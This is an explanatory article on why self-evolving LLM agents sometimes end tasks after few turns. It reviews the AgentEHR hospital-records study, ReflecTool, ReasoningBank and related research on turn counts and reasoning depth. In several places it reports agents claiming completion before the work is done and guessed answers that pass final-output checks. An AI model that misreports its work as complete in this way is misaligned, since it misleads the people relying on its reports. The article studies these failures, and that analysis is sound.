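# Premature termination in self-evolving LLM agents: why some stop after few turns, and what turn counts show about reasoning depth

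## How a self-evolving agent works and how a run ends

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. For example, it searches a database, opens a file or runs a program, reads the result, and continues in this way until the task ends. A self-evolving agent also changes itself based on its earlier attempts, most simply by keeping written lessons from them. Premature termination is a fault in which an agent ends a task before meeting its requirements, or while further work would still be worthwhile.

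*AgentEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that work through hospital records, reported that some self-evolving agents finish after only a few turns. A turn is one action by the agent and the reply it gets. A low turn count can mean that the agent has learned a shorter route to the answer or that it stopped before checking enough, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

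### Turns inside a run

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early, simple version of the loop, in which a language model has three actions for using Wikipedia. search[entity] returns the first five sentences of a page, lookup[string] returns the next sentence on that page containing the string, and finish[answer] ends the task. Between actions the model may write a "thought", a line of free text that changes nothing outside the model and gets no reply.

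Suppose the question is which of two magazines is older. The model works out that it needs both founding dates and searches for the first magazine. The harness, which is the software that carries out the model's actions and sets limits, runs the search and adds the result to the history. The result shows that the first magazine began in 1844. The model then reads the whole history and searches for the second magazine, which began in 1989. On the third turn, it compares the dates and calls finish with the name of the first magazine. These three turns make up one run, which is a single attempt at a task.

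In symbols, the model at turn i draws an action aᵢ from its policy π, the probabilities it gives to possible actions in view of the task X and the history Hᵢ₋₁ of earlier actions and replies:

aᵢ ~ π(a | Hᵢ₋₁, X)

The environment returns a reply oᵢ, the harness adds the pair (aᵢ, oᵢ) to the history, and the cycle repeats until the model picks an action that ends the run. The model chooses this action the same way it chooses any other, so any text in its context, including a lesson from an earlier run, can make it more or less likely to finish at a given turn. Unless the harness includes a separate check, nothing besides the model examines whether the work is done.

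Many current agents have no finish tool. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the loop ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user, according to the company's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. OpenAI counts everything from the user's request to that closing message as one turn. *Agent loop*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, counts each pass through the loop as a turn. Its example, a bug fix, takes three turns with tool calls and a fourth for the closing text. The same run would be one turn under OpenAI's definition.

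### Evolution cycles between runs

A second loop runs outside the first. After a run ends, a self-evolving agent uses the record of it to revise itself, and the revised agent takes the next task. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write one such evolution cycle as

Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ)

where Πⱼ is the agent as it stood for task j, τⱼ the record of its run, rⱼ the feedback on that run, and f the procedure that turns these into a new agent. In the magazine example, the agent might store the note "for questions of age, search each title and read the first sentence". The next run, about two different magazines, then begins with that note already in view.

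Memory of this kind is only one part that can change. ReasoningBank, one of the systems in the survey, saves strategies drawn from successful and failed runs for the agent to consult later. Other systems rewrite the agent's standing instructions. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes its own library of skills, which amounts to making new tools. The Self-Challenging Agent changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, by inventing coding problems, solving them, and training on the solutions that worked. Gao and colleagues also include the agent's architecture, the way its parts connect. They require a change to persist and alter later behaviour, so following an instruction once does not count.

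That requirement makes agents that only reflect a borderline case. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent built from an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes down what went wrong. The actor then retries the task with the reflection in its memory, and the cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts a result or the attempts run out. The memory holds one to three reflections, and the weights never change. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text game, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 successive trials, while a version without reflection stopped improving after six or seven trials.

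Reflexion repeats whole runs, but it applies the lessons from each run to another attempt at the same task. Gao and colleagues therefore group it with methods that adapt within a task, though they treat the boundary of that category as a matter of degree. In one version, the agent reflected if it had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or had taken more than 30 actions. Both conditions detect runs that go on too long, but neither would detect a run that stopped too soon. This matters little in ALFWorld, because the game itself registers success.

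Premature termination happens in the inner loop. An agent can go through fifty evolution cycles and still end every run after three turns, and an agent that never evolves can also stop too early. The outer loop matters because it changes the model's input, or the model itself, before the next run.

### How a run ends

The most familiar way for a run to end is for the agent to declare the task complete. The agent can also report that it cannot do the task, refuse it, or hand control back to the user with a question. A limit on turns, time or history length can cut the run off. The run can also end when the model writes malformed output that the harness treats as a stop.

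*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recorded such endings for 27 models on eight kinds of task. It used one label for a normal ending and four for failures: history too long, invalid format, invalid action, and task limit exceeded. On lateral-thinking puzzles, 82.5% of runs hit the task limit, which covered both running out of turns and repeating the same output for many turns. On database tasks, 53.3% of runs ended on an invalid format, because the harness checked the format strictly and allowed no second try. These shares describe the models of 2023, but they show how much the harness affects the recorded endings. A less strict harness would have let some of those database runs continue.

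A run recorded as ending normally may still have failed its task. On the operating-system tasks in AgentBench, 75.0% of runs ended normally, but the average success rate across the models was 10.8%.

Some runs end without the agent deciding to stop. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified the final messages of 443 runs that ended without being forced to, all on research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agent claimed completion in 86.7% of them. In 5.0% it announced a next step but the run ended there, in 4.3% it wrote a tool call as ordinary text, so nothing executed, and in 1.6% it waited for approval from a user who was not there. The last group is debatable, since asking for approval is sensible when somebody can answer. These last three groups make up about 11% of the stops. In 66% of them, another run of the same model on the same task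 later reached a better score, compared with 39.6% for completion claims. Counting all short runs as overconfidence would therefore wrongly include runs that ended because of formatting errors.

Conversely, a turn limit can make a finished task look like a failure. In Anthropic's bug-fix example, the tests pass on the third turn and the closing message takes a fourth. With a limit of three, the bug would be fixed, but the run would be marked as an error and have no final response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons* shows how the harness records that a run hit its turn limit and, separately, what the model was doing at that moment. Refusals also have their own marker.

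How an agent ends a run depends partly on which endings are available to it. *ImpasseBench*, the test set introduced in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), pairs code-repair tasks with versions in which something blocks the repair, such as a refusal to let the agent edit a file. In the blocked versions, the agent should hand the task over to a person. Agents gathered enough evidence of the obstacle in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, but still used up their whole budget in 33.5%. Adding a tool for escalating to a human cut budget exhaustion from 34.0% to 6.7% without retraining, which suggests that much of it happened because the agents had no acceptable way to stop.

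A harness can also reject an agent's attempt to stop, and some respond by instructing it to keep working. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests a scheme in which an agent may declare completion only if it links every required claim to evidence in the run's record and a program can reconstruct the claimed value from that evidence. Liu points out that a claim supported by the record can still be false.

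### Two senses of "premature"

In the first sense, a stop is premature when the task's requirements remain unmet. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, turn this into a test for AgentScope, their tool for diagnosing failed runs:

premature = ¬ goalMet(output_last, endReq(H))

Here H is the full history, and ¬ means "not". The function endReq(H) extracts the task's conditions for finishing from the history, including any required parts such as an explanation or a confidence level, and goalMet checks whether the last output satisfies them. A language model can make this check, in which case goalMet returns yes or no. The same catalogue of failures includes the reverse fault, "termination miss", in which the agent keeps acting after giving its final answer.

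The test is clear, but it checks only the final output, so an agent that fills in every required part with guesses can pass. A run cut off by the turn limit will fail even though the agent never chose to stop, so evaluators need to determine how the run ended before applying the test. On a blocked task, a correct decision to hand the task over can also fail, because the repair is still missing. Diagnoses can also be wrong. Bi and colleagues planted failures of ten types in 303 runs, and AgentScope's diagnoses included the right type in only 42% to 46% of them.

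A run ends prematurely in the second sense if it stops when further work would still be worth the resources it would use. This sense suits tasks with no natural end point, such as making a program faster, where an agent can meet every stated requirement and still miss large gains. Zheng and colleagues study tasks of this kind and derive a formal stopping rule for them. The record of a stopped run doesn't show what further turns would have achieved, but one can estimate their value from other runs of the same task.

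We can't answer either question just from knowing that a run was short. Yao and colleagues allowed up to seven steps on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two or more Wikipedia passages, and only 0.84% of the correct answers used all seven. For many of those questions, a run of three or four turns is the right length.

The correctness of the answer also does not show whether a stop was premature. Suppose the agent in the magazine example stops after its first search. It has seen the date 1844, assumes that the other magazine is newer, and names the first. The answer is right and would pass a test of the final output. But the stop was premature in the second sense, because one more quick search could have overturned the answer. If the task had asked the agent to check both dates, the stop would be premature in the first sense too. Now suppose an agent looks up both magazines, but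 one page gives the wrong founding year. The agent compares the dates properly and answers wrongly. Stopping was still reasonable, because both sources seemed sound and did not conflict.

Both patterns occur in real runs. Yao and colleagues checked by hand 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from their agent, which used PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model. Of the answers marked correct, 6% relied on invented facts or reasoning. Of those marked wrong, 29% were essentially right but worded differently from the official answer. These samples are small, come from an old model, and do not measure early stopping directly, but they show that judging a stop by whether the answer was marked correct would mislabel some runs in each direction.

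### Reasoning depth

Reasoning depth is the number of dependent steps of evidence and inference that support an answer. A step adds depth only if it needs the result of the one before. To find the oldest of three magazines, an agent looks up three dates, in any order, and compares them. The longest chain has two steps, finding a date and using it in the comparison. To find the year a magazine founder's university opened, the agent must first learn who the founder was, then which university, then the year, so the chain has three steps. If the agent searches once per turn and finishes in a separate turn, both runs take four turns.

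The turn count can also change while the depth stays the same. An agent that can send several tool calls at once could make all three magazine searches in its first turn and finish in its second. Yao and colleagues describe a frequent error in which the model gets stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, which adds turns but no support.

Reading the transcript only partly shows how an agent reasoned. The model does some inference between actions that may not appear in the text, and the reasons that do appear may be invented, as in the 6% of correct answers above. Stored lessons add another complication in a self-evolving agent. If an earlier run took five turns to establish a conclusion and saved it as a lesson, a new run can use that conclusion without repeating those turns. Its turn count would be just as low if the lesson were wrong or didn't fit the new case.

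## The clinical records study that reported the pattern

In January 2026, Liao and colleagues published AgentEHR, a set of test tasks in which an agent searches a patient's electronic health record and predicts what the hospital recorded next. The records come from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two databases of real hospital patients. The six tasks are predicting diagnoses, laboratory tests, microbiology tests, prescriptions, procedures and transfers between care units.

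All of the study's turn counts come from the diagnosis task, which was run on 528 MIMIC-IV cases with common conditions. An average record in this group has about 3,000 entries in 24 tables and covers a year. The agent must name every diagnosis category that applies, using the official names. On average, 12 of the 283 possible categories are correct.

The agent has 19 tools. Seven search the patient's record, three look up official names, three describe the tables, and four search medical texts and Wikipedia. The other two are `think`, which writes down a thought or a plan, and `finish`, which submits the answer. The harness allows up to 100 turns. A call to `think` uses a turn, as a search does, so some turns bring in no new evidence.

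Liao and colleagues also built their own agent, RetroSum, and compared it with existing ones. Long runs can overfill a model's context, the text it can read at once, so some agents compress their history. One of these, ReSum, periodically writes a summary and continues from that alone. A laboratory value that looked unimportant on turn 5 may drop out of the summary before a scan on turn 30 shows that it matters. RetroSum instead rereads its history every ten turns, writes a new summary and keeps the original history alongside it. A self-evolving version also retrieves written lessons from a similar earlier case. The model wrote these lessons after comparing its answers on 100 training cases per task with the correct ones.

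### Early and late endings

The comparison included two other self-evolving agents, which also had 100 training cases per task. ReflecTool, which stores experience with individual tools, tended to stop early. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the smallest Qwen model in the study, its "candidate selection" version ended 316 cases within 10 to 20 turns, or about 60% of the 528 cases if the researchers ran each case once. In contrast, ReasoningBank, which stores general strategies, reached the 100-turn limit in nearly 500 cases on weaker models.

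ReSum, which does not learn from earlier runs, also hit the limit often, while RetroSum's runs most commonly took 20 to 40 turns. Learning from past runs did not push all agents towards short runs, since one self-evolving agent stopped early, another rarely stopped before the limit, and RetroSum fell in between.

Liao and colleagues call ReflecTool's early endings premature termination. They write that in complex diagnosis, such speed often implies "superficial reasoning or a failure to conduct necessary differential diagnosis verifications". A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and verifying it means looking for evidence that distinguishes between them. Liao and colleagues describe the runs that reached the limit as agents stuck in loops, and RetroSum's 20 to 40 turns as efficient.

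This account is plausible, but the study does not test it. It includes no example of a ReflecTool run that ended within 20 turns, so readers cannot see which checks such a run skipped. RetroSum's showcase run ended on turn 20, at the edge of the range the study treats as suspicious.

### Premature closure in human diagnosis

Doctors call a similar fault premature closure, which means failing to consider reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 cases of diagnostic error, 33 of them fatal. Problems in the doctors' thinking contributed to 74% of the errors, and premature closure was the most common cause. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause. Because every case was an error, we can't use the study to estimate how often a quick diagnosis is wrong.

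Premature closure can happen even in a long investigation. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a 44-year-old man with headaches and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, a biopsy showed inflamed blood vessels, and his doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis. He felt better on steroids, but further scans showed the masses growing. The doctors kept the diagnosis and over time began to record it as certain in their notes. Four months after he first came in, a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The doctors had kept collecting evidence after they stopped questioning the diagnosis, so a count of tests and visits would have made the investigation look thorough.

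Experiments on speed give mixed results. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 58 medical students to diagnose 12 written cases. Some cases contained a misleading detail, such as past prostate cancer in a patient who actually had cirrhosis. When the detail came at the beginning, students spent less time on the case (0.44 seconds per word, against 0.49 without the detail) and their average accuracy score fell from 0.27 to 0.11. When it came at the end, accuracy still fell, to 0.17, but reading time did not change significantly.

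Reading time therefore gave a sign of the problem in one condition but not in the other. Al Essa and colleagues also warn that less reading time does not prove premature closure, since students may have read on only to confirm their first idea. Students were told to work as quickly as possible, which may have made the effect larger.

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, found the opposite relation between speed and error. They gave eight cases to each of 117 doctors training in internal medicine. The doctors took 115 seconds on average to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds to reach a wrong one. This may be partly because they solved the easier cases both quickly and correctly. Telling doctors to slow down does not seem to help much. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment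 in which this advice made trainee doctors take longer but did not make them more accurate.

Language models can commit to an answer too soon even outside a multi-turn run. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions. The five models they tested still picked one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time. They define premature closure in a model as committing to an answer when it would be safer to ask for clarification, decline, or refer the question to someone else. This definition does not depend on how many turns the model took.

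### Comparing run length with scores

If stopping early seriously hurt ReflecTool's performance, its diagnoses should have been worse than those of agents that kept going. Liao and colleagues scored diagnoses with F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's diagnoses that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct diagnoses that the agent found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

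In RetroSum's showcase run, the patient had cancer near the outlet of the bile duct. The agent submitted ten diagnoses, seven of which were among the 13 categories in the hospital's record. Precision was 7/10 = 0.70, recall was 7/13 = 0.54, and F1 was 0.61. If the agent had stopped after two correct diagnoses, its precision would have been 1.00, but its recall would have been 2/13 = 0.15 and its F1 0.27. Stopping before the list is complete should therefore lower an agent's F1.

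On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the scores for the diagnosis task were as follows.

| Agent | Self-evolving | Reported run length | Diagnosis F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Yes | Nearly 500 cases at the limit on weaker models | 0.039 |
| ReflecTool, candidate selection | Yes | 316 cases within 10 to 20 turns | 0.165 |
| ReSum | No | Often at the limit | 0.175 |
| RetroSum | No | Most often 20 to 40 turns | 0.237 |
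| RetroSum with stored lessons | Yes | Most often 20 to 40 turns | 0.251 |

Scores did not rise steadily with the number of turns. ReflecTool, which stopped early, beat both Reflexion (0.122) and ReAct (0.096), the simple loop of thoughts and actions. It also scored about four times as high as ReasoningBank and nearly as high as ReSum, although those two often used all 100 turns.

RetroSum did better than ReflecTool, and its runs were typically longer. But it also handles its history differently, so the extra turns may not explain the better results. The choice of model mattered more than either of these differences. With GPT-5-mini, plain ReAct scored 0.427 on diagnosis, slightly higher than both versions of RetroSum on the same model (0.402 and 0.413).

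These averages don't show that ReflecTool's short runs were harmless, because its score of 0.165 covers short and long runs together. If the 316 short runs averaged 0.10 and the other 212 averaged 0.26, the overall score would be about 0.16 and early stopping would look harmful. The overall score would be about the same if the short runs averaged 0.20 and the others 0.11, but early stopping would then look harmless. The published figures fit both cases because Liao and colleagues do not report scores by run length within any method.

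Even those figures could mislead, because an agent may finish easy cases sooner. A fairer comparison would use short and long runs of the same agent on the same case. The researchers sampled up to 256 runs to see how much repeated attempts help, but only with ReAct, ReSum and RetroSum. Reporting recall separately from precision would also help, since an agent that skips checks will probably miss diagnoses.

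The showcase run illustrates why it is hard to blame a wrong answer on too few turns. The agent failed to list fluid and electrolyte disorders, although it had seen the patient's low sodium six turns before it finished. It found the cancer but classified it as pancreatic, while the hospital had used a category for other digestive organs. More searching would probably not have fixed either mistake, though it might have turned up the lung cancer that was also on the hospital's list.

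The same run shows that an agent may spend few of its turns gathering evidence. The agent spent eight of its 20 turns reading descriptions of tables and only seven reading the patient's record. It spent the other five planning, summarizing, looking up official names and submitting the answer. It still found a good deal in those seven turns, because one of them retrieved a discharge summary that already named most of the patient's conditions.

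### Failed runs and what their length hides

Liao and colleagues sort errors into six types. Three of them are forms of repetition:

- The agent makes exactly the same tool call five turns in a row.
- It makes nearly identical calls to one tool for ten turns in a row.
- It comes back to similar calls more than 15 times over the whole run.

A fourth type covers calls to tools that don't exist and calls with invalid arguments. All four can pad out a run.

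The "no prediction" category covers empty answers, answers that the scoring program cannot read, runs that reach the limit without an answer, and malformed tool calls that the harness treats as a decision to stop. These malformed calls can end a run while the agent is still working. In one example, the agent tried on turn 63 to look up a very long list of keywords among the official diagnosis names, but it put the request inside a call to finish, so the harness ended the run and found no valid answer. A ReflecTool run that ended this way on turn 15 would count as an early ending, but the study does not report how many of the 316 early endings happened this way.

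In the remaining type, "no candidate tool", the agent never looks up the official names. One such run lasted 101 turns. The agent spent almost all of them searching the record by keyword, then submitted free-text answers such as "Lung cancer" and "Pneumothorax". The task's instructions require the agent to match its diagnoses to the official list, so the run used every turn it had without meeting a requirement. The researchers say an answer produced this way can never match a valid entry, which may be too strong, since a model could guess a simple category name such as "Thyroid disorders". But a run that skips the lookup is inadequate at any length, and one more turn could have been enough to do it.

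This error and the repetitive ones were the most common in failed runs. The self-evolving RetroSum made 92.3% fewer total errors than ReasoningBank, so part of its advantage may come from looking up names and avoiding loops rather than from better judgement about when to stop.

Liao and colleagues attribute ReasoningBank's very long runs to lossy compression, in which the agent loses important details from its history and keeps searching for them. This explanation makes sense for ReSum, which replaces its history with summaries. It is harder to apply to ReasoningBank, which the paper's own comparison of methods lists as doing no summarization.

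ReasoningBank may also have lost information if a sliding window dropped the oldest text when the context filled up. The study limited the context to 64,000 tokens, or word fragments, and the researchers mention sliding windows when discussing tighter limits, but they don't test whether this caused the loops. The model clearly mattered, since ReasoningBank's diagnosis score rose from 0.039 to 0.252 on the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, the same score as RetroSum without stored lessons.

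### Measuring whether the agent had enough evidence

Later medical studies measure more directly what information an agent had when it answered. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, and the models could request one piece of clinical information per turn. Models that obtained a larger share of the available information were more accurate overall (correlation 0.69). The models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the last. Several requested only one or two items and answered without seeing genetic results that matter for choosing a treatment.

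The correlation is across different models, so it may partly reflect that stronger models both ask for more and reason better. The number of requests is also an imperfect measure of the information obtained, because only 58.8% of requests in the study released any. Many of the others were invalid or asked for results that were not yet available.

*ClinEnv* (2026), a simulation built from hospital records, also measures turns and information separately. Across seven models, the share of relevant information a model obtained correlated with the quality of its decisions (0.865). Models that took more turns tended to obtain slightly less of that information (−0.404) and to order more unnecessary laboratory tests (0.644). With only seven models, the −0.404 correlation could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that longer runs collect more useful evidence.

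The most direct test of early stopping comes from Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*. They revealed 1,050 published medical cases to models, one observation per turn. After each observation, the model either waited or chose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the run. Three other language models had marked the first turn in each case at which the evidence ruled out every diagnosis but the correct one, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. A diagnosis before the marked turn counts as premature even if it is correct.

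Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered too early in 99.1% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 24.6%. Feng and colleagues then held back early answers until the marked turn. Accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points in the cases where models had originally answered too early. This is good evidence that stopping too soon can cause wrong diagnoses, because the researchers changed when the models stopped instead of only comparing short and long runs.

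Letting models write out more reasoning before each decision had the opposite effect. With this setting on, Qwen3-32B collected less evidence, and the share of cases in which it answered too early rose from 35.3% to 99.6%. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 13.9%.

These gains may not carry over to AgentEHR. In the test by Feng and colleagues, a model that waits always receives the next observation, while an agent searching a hospital record has to decide where to look and may find nothing. Researchers could run a similar experiment on ReflecTool's 316 early endings by reopening each run where the agent called finish, giving it ten more turns, and comparing the new answer with the old one. If the scores rose, ReflecTool had been missing correct diagnoses by stopping early. If they stayed the same, the agent either had enough evidence already or did not know how to use the extra turns, and researchers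 would have to read the runs to find out which.

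## How stored experience can shorten a run

ReflecTool starts each new case with full records of earlier successes and written advice on each tool, both drawn from its training cases. These can save turns by sparing the agent some trial and error, but the agent could also learn from them to stop too early.

### How ReflecTool learns

Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *REFLECTOOL*, designed the method for 18 medical tasks, ranging from exam questions to searches of hospital databases. The model's weights never change. All the learning happens in a training stage, where the method has the correct answers. Each training case goes through five steps:

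1. The agent attempts the task X, which produces a first run, C₁.
2. A language model compares C₁ with the correct answer y and writes a suggestion.
3. The agent tries again with C₁ and the suggestion in view, which produces a second run, C₂.
4. If C₂ ends in the correct answer, the method stores it as an example.
5. The model then compares the two runs, writes advice on each action they used, and merges it with the advice from earlier cases.

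If M is the memory and y(C₂) is the answer that the second run gave, the storage rule is

M ← M ∪ {(X, C₂)} if y(C₂) = y; otherwise M stays the same.

If the second attempt at a case fails, the agent therefore stores neither an example nor advice from it. The advice in step 5 covers the tools and three other actions (Plan, Think and Finish), so the agent collects advice on finishing as well as on searching.

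When a new case arrives, the method searches for stored tasks with similar wording. It ranks them with BM25, a standard formula that scores the words two texts share, and adds the most similar successful ones to the agent's prompt. The agent proposes its next action, and a verifier (another language model call) checks it against the advice for that type of action.

The verifier works in one of two ways. In iterative refinement, it rewrites the action up to n times. If aᵢ⁰ is the agent's proposal at turn i and aᵢʲ is the version after j rewrites, the agent carries out

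aᵢ = aᵢʲ if aᵢʲ = aᵢʲ⁻¹; otherwise aᵢⁿ.

For example, the agent proposes a search for "sodium", and the verifier changes it to "serum sodium". If the next rewrite is also "serum sodium", refinement ends and the search runs. This rule ends only the checking of that action, and the run continues.

In candidate selection, the agent proposes several actions and the verifier picks the one it predicts will be most effective. The main experiments used two rewrites for refinement and two candidates for selection.

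### How the method could favour short runs

An agent that sees a stored successful run may copy its length as well as its technique. That run may be much shorter than the work that went into it, because during the second attempt the agent can still read everything it found in the first. The suggestion given to the agent comes from a model that has seen the correct answer, so it may point directly to that answer.

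Suppose an agent makes nine searches to find the cause of a patient's anaemia and then names the wrong one. It then receives a suggestion to look at the iron results. On the second attempt, it makes that one search and answers correctly. The memory stores only the second attempt, so an agent that retrieves it for another patient gets an example with one search and no record of the earlier nine.

The storage rule also accepts a correct answer whether the agent reached it by careful investigation or by a lucky guess. In the ReflecTool paper, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a correct result does not guarantee a sound process.

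The problem is harder to avoid when the answer is a list, as in AgentEHR's diagnosis task. An agent will rarely match all of a patient's diagnoses exactly, so a practical version of the rule needs a cut-off for how much of the list must match. With a low cut-off, the agent would store runs that stopped with half the diagnoses missing.

Advice on finishing could tend to shorten runs ("Answer once the evidence supports it") or lengthen them ("check every abnormal result first"). Under iterative refinement, though, neither kind would have much effect on when the agent stops, because the verifier reads the finish advice only after the agent has proposed to finish. The verifier's instructions let it change an action's content but not its type, so it can reword the final answer but is not supposed to replace the finish with another search.

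Candidate selection gives the advice more influence, because one candidate may be a search and the other a finish. Suppose each proposed action has a 5% chance of being a finish, whatever the turn. Without a verifier, runs would last 20 turns on average. With two independent candidates, the chance that at least one is a finish is

1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

If the verifier always chose to finish when it could, the average run would drop to about 10 turns. If it always chose to search when it could, the run would end only when both candidates were finishes. The probability of that is 0.05² = 0.0025 per turn, so the average run would last 400 turns. In practice the chance of finishing changes as evidence comes in, but a slight bias in the verifier could still change run lengths greatly. AgentEHR's count of 316 early endings came from the version with candidate selection.

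An action limit in the prompt is a simpler possible explanation. The published ReflecTool prompt limits the agent to 15 actions and requires it to finish on the last one. If the version in AgentEHR kept that instruction, many of the runs that ended between 10 and 20 turns could have ended because the agent followed it, with little contribution from its memory.

In the AgentEHR study, Liao and colleagues report the early endings but do not test any of these explanations. To test copying, researchers could find a short and a long successful run for each training case, then give the agent only the short runs in one experiment and only the long runs in another. If agents copy length, the short examples should produce shorter runs. A third experiment could remove only the finish advice, and a fourth only the 15-action limit. All four would need to record how many correct diagnoses the agent found,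 because a shorter run is worse only if it finds fewer.

The ReflecTool paper includes an experiment that removes parts of the memory, but it doesn't settle the question. Without the advice on actions, the average score of the candidate selection version fell from 60.28 to 55.61 on samples from five datasets, which shows that the advice was useful. However, the experiment removed the advice on every action at once, and it measured scores, not turns.

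In other results from the paper, ReflecTool searched more than simpler agents. On medical knowledge questions, ReAct often answered directly, while ReflecTool used tools for a larger share of its actions. In one example, the agents had to decide whether a certain type of small liver tumour counts as early cancer. Reflexion searched once, found nothing relevant, and answered "maybe" on its fourth action. ReflecTool searched again with a more specific query, found a study of that exact question, and correctly answered "no" on its sixth. This is one hand-picked case, but it shows that the method can lengthen a run when another search is worthwhile.

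### How closely agents follow stored examples

The copying explanation depends on agents imitating what they retrieve, and there is good evidence that they do. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that store past tasks and use them as examples. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this "experience following".

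The study of the hospital agent measured the resemblance with a program that detects plagiarism in code, so the agent was reusing the substance of old solutions. The study did not measure whether the agent also copied the number of turns. Such copying seems likely when a solution has a fixed series of steps, but less certain for an open-ended search, where the agent decides after each result whether to go on.

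Because agents imitate stored records, what they store is very important. Xiong and colleagues gave the hospital agent 2,392 questions and a starting memory of 100 records, then compared four rules for adding new records.

| What the hospital agent stored | Accuracy | Final number of records |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89% | 100 |
| Every run | 13.04% | 2,411 |
| Runs that the agent itself declared complete | 31.35% | 1,881 |
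| Runs whose answer matched the correct one | 38.86% | 1,012 |

Storing every run was worse than storing nothing, because the agent copied its earlier mistakes and then saved the copies as new examples. Storing only the runs that the agent judged finished helped a great deal, but storing only the runs with correct answers helped more. ReflecTool filters by the correct answer, so its memory should contain fewer wrong answers, but it can still store runs that reached the right answer through a poor search.

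Deleting records that cause errors in later runs could help with that. In another experiment, the system removed a record if the agent had retrieved it at least five times and the tasks that used it had scored poorly on average. When tasks were scored against correct answers, the hospital agent's accuracy rose to 42.65% and its memory shrank to 784 records. A rule like this could remove an example that looks fine on its own but leads the agent to skip a check in later runs.

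This kind of deletion needs reliable scores, however. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion reduced the network agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%.

### Storing strategies instead of whole runs

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent short written strategies rather than a complete earlier run. Each strategy has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of explanation.

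When a task arrives, ReasoningBank finds the most similar past task by comparing numerical representations of the tasks' meanings, and adds the strategies from that past task to the agent's instructions. After the run, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The model then writes up to three new strategies, which describe methods that worked if the run succeeded or mistakes to avoid if it failed. ReasoningBank adds these to its memory and never deletes any.

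The instructions for judging web tasks cover the process as well as the answer. If a user asks for a shop's most-searched products, for example, the judge should check that the agent sorted the products by number of searches. ReflecTool's storage rule has no such check. The web judge was right only 72.7% of the time on a set of shopping tasks, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates.

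Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on WebArena, a collection of tasks on realistic websites, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software projects. They compared it with Synapse, which stores whole successful runs, and with an agent that has no memory. The table gives the success rate and the average number of turns.

| Tasks and model | No memory | Synapse | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
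| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5%, 9.7 turns | 42.1%, 9.2 turns | 48.8%, 8.3 turns |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7%, 8.8 turns | 47.7%, 8.5 turns | 53.9%, 7.4 turns |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7%, 8.0 turns | 42.6%, 7.9 turns | 46.3%, 7.3 turns |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2%, 30.3 turns | 35.4%, 30.7 turns | 38.8%, 27.5 turns |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0%, 21.1 turns | 53.4%, 21.0 turns | 57.4%, 19.8 turns |

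With ReasoningBank, the agents took fewer turns and solved more tasks in every row. If they had mainly learned from the memory to give up sooner, their success rates should have fallen.

Synapse's memory is closer to ReflecTool's, but giving the agent whole successful runs as examples made little difference to the number of turns, and in one row the average rose slightly. This is evidence against the idea that such examples generally make agents stop early. However, Synapse's examples did not come from second attempts made with the answer available, so they may not have been unusually short.

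Ouyang and colleagues also looked at successful and failed runs separately on four WebArena sites. With memory, successful runs were on average 1.0 to 2.1 turns shorter, and failed runs 0.2 to 1.4 turns shorter. They conclude that memory mainly helps agents reach solutions faster, rather than simply cutting failed attempts short. This is reasonable, but memory changed which tasks succeeded, so the successful runs with and without memory cover different tasks, as do the failed runs. The averages could also hide a few failed runs that stopped too soon.

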